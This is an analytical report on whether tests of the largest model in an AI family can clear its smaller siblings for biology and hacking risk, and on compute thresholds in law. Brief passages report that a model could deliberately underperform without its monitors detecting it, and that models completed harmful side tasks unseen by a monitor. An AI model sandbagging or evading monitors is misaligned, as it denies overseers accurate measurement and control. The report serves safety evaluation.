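When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it ran its threshold tests and worst-case retraining only on the 120b model, relying on the inference that if a larger model doesn't cross a threshold, a smaller one won't either. Anthropic has stated this reasoning more openly. In its summaries of the Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. The higher autonomy threshold covers AI that could do or greatly accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic applies the same conclusion to it. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12.

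Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, got a lighter assessment because it is "not at the frontier". Anthropic ran only automated tests of its ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, and none involving human experts or participants. Anthropic still treats Haiku as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers significant help with making known weapons, but concluded that it is below the higher threshold, CB-2, because more capable models are also below it.

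There is a good case for this practice, because tests with human experts are slow and expensive, and a developer with a fixed budget learns more by testing its strongest model thoroughly than by testing three models superficially. In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, a review of an earlier release, the blogger thezvi adds that robust data on that level of capability already existed because Anthropic had tested stronger models. The review accepts that a faster and cheaper model has some advantages, but argues that they would be worrying only in a strange case.

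However, the comparison holds only on "most" tests, and the inference is valid only if it holds on every test that matters. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and the larger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of a biology test. Anthropic plausibly argues that this isn't worrying because Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to carry out long research tasks. The exception still shows that a model's overall rank doesn't determine its rank on each component of a dangerous task.

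The gap between tiers can also be very small. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 approached or matched Opus 4.6, then its leading model, on several evaluations. When the gap is this small, it is safe to infer that the smaller model is below the threshold only if the larger model is well below it.

Errors can also spread through these comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If evaluators underestimated Fable 5's capabilities, the mistake would carry over to every model they cleared by comparison with it. Separate tests of each model would be less accurate, but they would be less likely to all be wrong at once.

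### A family divided by a threshold

OpenAI sells its GPT-6 models in named tiers, which SecurityWeek describes as permanent capability tiers, and does not disclose their sizes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the largest model, Astra, is the company's first to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI could not infer from that result whether the lower tiers, Sol and Luna, also reach that level, so it tested them.

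It concluded that both are High, one level down. These are the hacking results, with Astra's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym as reported by Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known vulnerabilities) | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, internal version (recent vulnerabilities) | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
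| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| ExploitGym (building working exploits) | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

No lower tier beat a higher one on any of the five tests, which supports the assumption behind the downward inference. The gap between tiers depends heavily on the test. Astra scored 1.2 times as much as Sol on the ordinary version of ExploitBench and 5.7 times as much on the internal version. OpenAI suspects that the ordinary version inflates scores because models may have seen its older vulnerabilities in training. Astra had also hit the ceiling of the ordinary version.

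On Sandbox Bench, the difference between Astra and Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two were equally capable, Astra would get at least 10 of their 11 combined successes only about 0.2% of the time.

The token budget also affects which model scores higher. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score than GPT-6 Sol on both SEC-Bench Pro (79.1%) and ExploitGym (30.3%), but it used more tokens. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol did about as well on SEC-Bench Pro and better on ExploitGym. A developer that compares models at their default settings may therefore rank them differently than an attacker who can pay for longer runs.

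In biology, OpenAI did use the downward inference for Luna, skipping the Critical tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. This assumes that models rank in the same order on the harder tests as on the easier ones, but the order of the models that took the Critical tests varied from test to test. GPT-6 Sol came slightly closer to the Critical level than Astra on two of the four tests (0.534 against 0.528, where the level is 0.600, and 0.463 against 0.45, where it is 0.75). On a third test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closest.

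The decision about Luna still looks reasonable, because the reversals were small and every model fell short of the Critical level on every test by a much larger margin. In other words, δ seems to be small compared with T − L. The decision depends more on that margin than on any rule that smaller models always score lower.

A test score alone doesn't determine the classification, either. OpenAI treats Luna as High even though it exceeded the indicative High level on only two of four biology tests. For hacking, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a classification based on all the evidence.

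### Where the downward inference is weakest

Specialised training can change which of two sibling models scores higher, as the Qwen3 hacking results showed. Developers also decide how much dangerous skill to train into each model. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5* reports that Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on hacking tasks and found it much less able to perform dangerous hacking tasks than its Opus models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* likewise attributes part of Opus 5's weakness in hacking and biology to Anthropic's avoiding relevant training. Retraining could close part of such a gap.

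OpenAI's security models suggest that specialised training doesn't always overcome a difference in tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for security research. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated it again before launch and found that it was still High but not Critical. It scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, 1.8 points above Sol, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. GPT-6 Cyber, built on Astra, scored 48.5%, about 6 points above Astra.

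If the same training added 6 points to GPT-6 Sol's score, it would still be 14 points behind Astra. But these figures come from separate reports, possibly with different token budgets, and the Qwen models probably had more room to improve with extra training. It therefore makes sense to retest after specialised training, even though it didn't change OpenAI's classification in this case.

The training changed refusals more than capability. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced offensive work on an internal OpenAI benchmark, while the standard version with its guardrails completed 1.5%. Two models with almost the same capability can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to someone with bad intentions.

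**Many cheap copies** can compensate for a lower success rate. Luna succeeded on 11.6% of ExploitGym challenges and Sol on 22.1%. If every challenge were equally hard and attempts were independent, two attempts by Luna would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.116)² ≈ 22%

of the time, the same as one attempt by Sol. Five attempts would slightly exceed Astra's 42.4%. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so Luna probably solves some easy ones reliably and fails the others however often it tries. On the internal version of ExploitBench, where Luna solved nothing, extra copies might not help at all. More copies are a serious concern when a small model sometimes succeeds, and much less so when it lacks a necessary skill.

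The concern is greatest for open models such as gpt-oss-20b, which people can run offline on ordinary hardware. A company can monitor a closed model, limit how often someone uses it and withdraw it. None of these measures works after someone has downloaded the weights. A threshold defined by what one model can do does not account for this difference, so it may make sense to set a lower threshold for open models.

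A model's tendencies and safeguards can't be inferred from its capability. Pulse 2.0 reports that Sonnet 5 showed somewhat higher rates of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in an automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the risk from such behaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic assessed this risk separately for Haiku 5.5, reasoning that a less capable model can still pose it.

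In the GPT-6 family, the smaller models also resisted misuse less well. OpenAI tested them with prompts that other models had written to get around refusals, without the extra filters it uses in its products. Astra, the largest model, refused 97.3% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology, but Astra's results alone would have overstated how well the smaller models refuse such requests. On the hacking prompts, though, Luna refused more often than Sol.

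Finally, the downward inference fails if the largest model's score understates its ability. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra habitually does so, but a developer that clears a whole family based on one model's score needs to be especially sure that the model didn't underperform deliberately.

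### Forecasting the next model

Early safety policies used the upward inference to schedule tests. A developer would test again whenever effective compute, the measure of progress, had grown by a set factor. The factor was two in OpenAI's first framework and four in Anthropic's, both from 2023, and six in Google's, from 2024. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points to a score, these factors allow gains of about 6, 12 and 16 points between tests. An evaluator therefore needs to set the score that triggers safeguards at least that many points below the score that would be dangerous.

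The approach is hard to apply in practice because developers can easily count training compute but can estimate the effect of better algorithms only by measuring how much better the resulting models are. The multiplier can also differ between abilities. A new training method might improve hacking as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but barely improve persuasion, so developers can't use a single figure to schedule tests for both.

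OpenAI and Google dropped their fixed factors when they revised their policies in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 around regular risk reports, and its assessments of the 5.5 models rely on test results and comparisons with earlier models. In practice, new versions and new kinds of training now prompt reassessment even when size hasn't changed. For instance, OpenAI classified the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna even though it had already classified the July versions.

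Google uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the dangerous level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of its hacking levels but had not reached the level itself, and that a later version might reach it within months. This kind of alert works without an exact forecast if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the improvement likely before the next round of tests.

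That improvement can be very large. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The odds of success grew more than eightfold in those three months, and the company warned that upcoming models might reach its High level. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100% within another two months. The trend could therefore show that the test would soon be too easy, but not how close the models were to a dangerous ability.

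Thresholds are hard to judge partly because they describe real-world achievements. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and parts of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but OpenAI reports that it never assembled a complete working attack on its own. Nobody knows how many benchmark points separate finding those flaws and parts from assembling a complete attack. OpenAI also cautions that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

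Floor effects make this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 of 22 targets on Sandbox Bench, and Astra, the next flagship, solved 10 (45%). A score of 1 in 22 is compatible with a true success rate from almost zero to about 23%, and it was no basis for predicting Astra's result. ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, would have been more useful for forecasting because Sol was well above the floor.

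Based on test results and expert judgement, OpenAI warned in August 2026, before releasing Astra, that it could not rule out the model having Critical hacking capability. But this was an early assessment of an existing model, not a forecast from smaller ones. The measures that followed also had little to do with size. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A trigger based on parameter count would have missed this kind of training.

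Developers can also predict a crossing too early. After Anthropic released Opus 4.5, thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the company expected to treat later models as ASL-4 for autonomy, one step above the safety level it applied at the time. Almost a year later, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not crossed its higher autonomy threshold. Anthropic had redefined its thresholds in between, so this isn't a clear case of a failed forecast, but it does show that a trend is hard to check against a threshold that has changed.

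### Which areas the policies cover

Neither inference can trigger safeguards in an area where a policy has no threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Of the four areas compared in this report's studies, only hacking falls within a tracked category. OpenAI lists self-replication and deliberate underperformance as research categories, for which it is still developing tests, and handles persuasion outside the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these categories may change.

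Anthropic's higher thresholds for the 5.5 models cover chemical and biological weapons and autonomy. Its separate assessment of alignment risk is more closely related to self-reasoning. One test measured how often models completed a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, so part of that gap reflects willingness rather than ability.

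For Gemini 2.5, Google tested hacking, chemical and nuclear hazards, AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Deceptive alignment draws on self-reasoning. Later in 2025, Google brought persuasion into its framework by adding a level for harmful manipulation. Size comparisons for persuasion are therefore relevant mainly to Google's policy.

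### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have to decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested them, and three laws use training compute for this:

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
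| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | Similar revenue condition; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model is an exception. California's law counts the compute used for the main training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework in which they define their own capability thresholds. Legislators amended New York's law in 2026 to bring it close to California's.

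All three laws therefore use compute to determine who has to assess a model, not whether the model is dangerous. Compute suits that purpose fairly well. A developer can calculate it before training begins, while a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model. Underperforming on tests doesn't lower a model's compute, and outsiders can often estimate the figure from hardware and training time. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies and most academic researchers.

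The case against it is that models with less compute can be just as capable. Estimates from Epoch AI, and a calculation for gpt-oss, put four models on different sides of the two lines:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | no | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | at most about 7.6 × 10^24 | no | no |

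The gpt-oss figure comes from the 2.1 million GPU-hours that OpenAI gives for the training run. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the limit is

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

and the real figure is probably less than half of that, because chips rarely run at full speed. OpenAI considered this model risky enough to simulate a well-funded attacker, yet it falls below all three legal thresholds.

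GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both outscore GPT-4.5 on Epoch's capability index, but only GPT-4.5 is above California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Counting all of GPT-5's post-training compute might bring it closer to the threshold. Kimi K2.5 would reach it only if the figure for its training compute were too low by a factor of 17.

A legal threshold can also fall between models in the same family. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while the 8B model used about a thirtieth as much. The law therefore exempts the smaller model based on its compute, without any test of either model. That is probably right for most families when they first come out, but a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as smaller models become more capable.

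Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover many harmless ones and shift the burden towards smaller developers. The Commission's power to designate individual models below the threshold is more targeted, because the Commission can consider test results and the number of users. An earlier version of New York's bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, addressed one way of avoiding the threshold by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.
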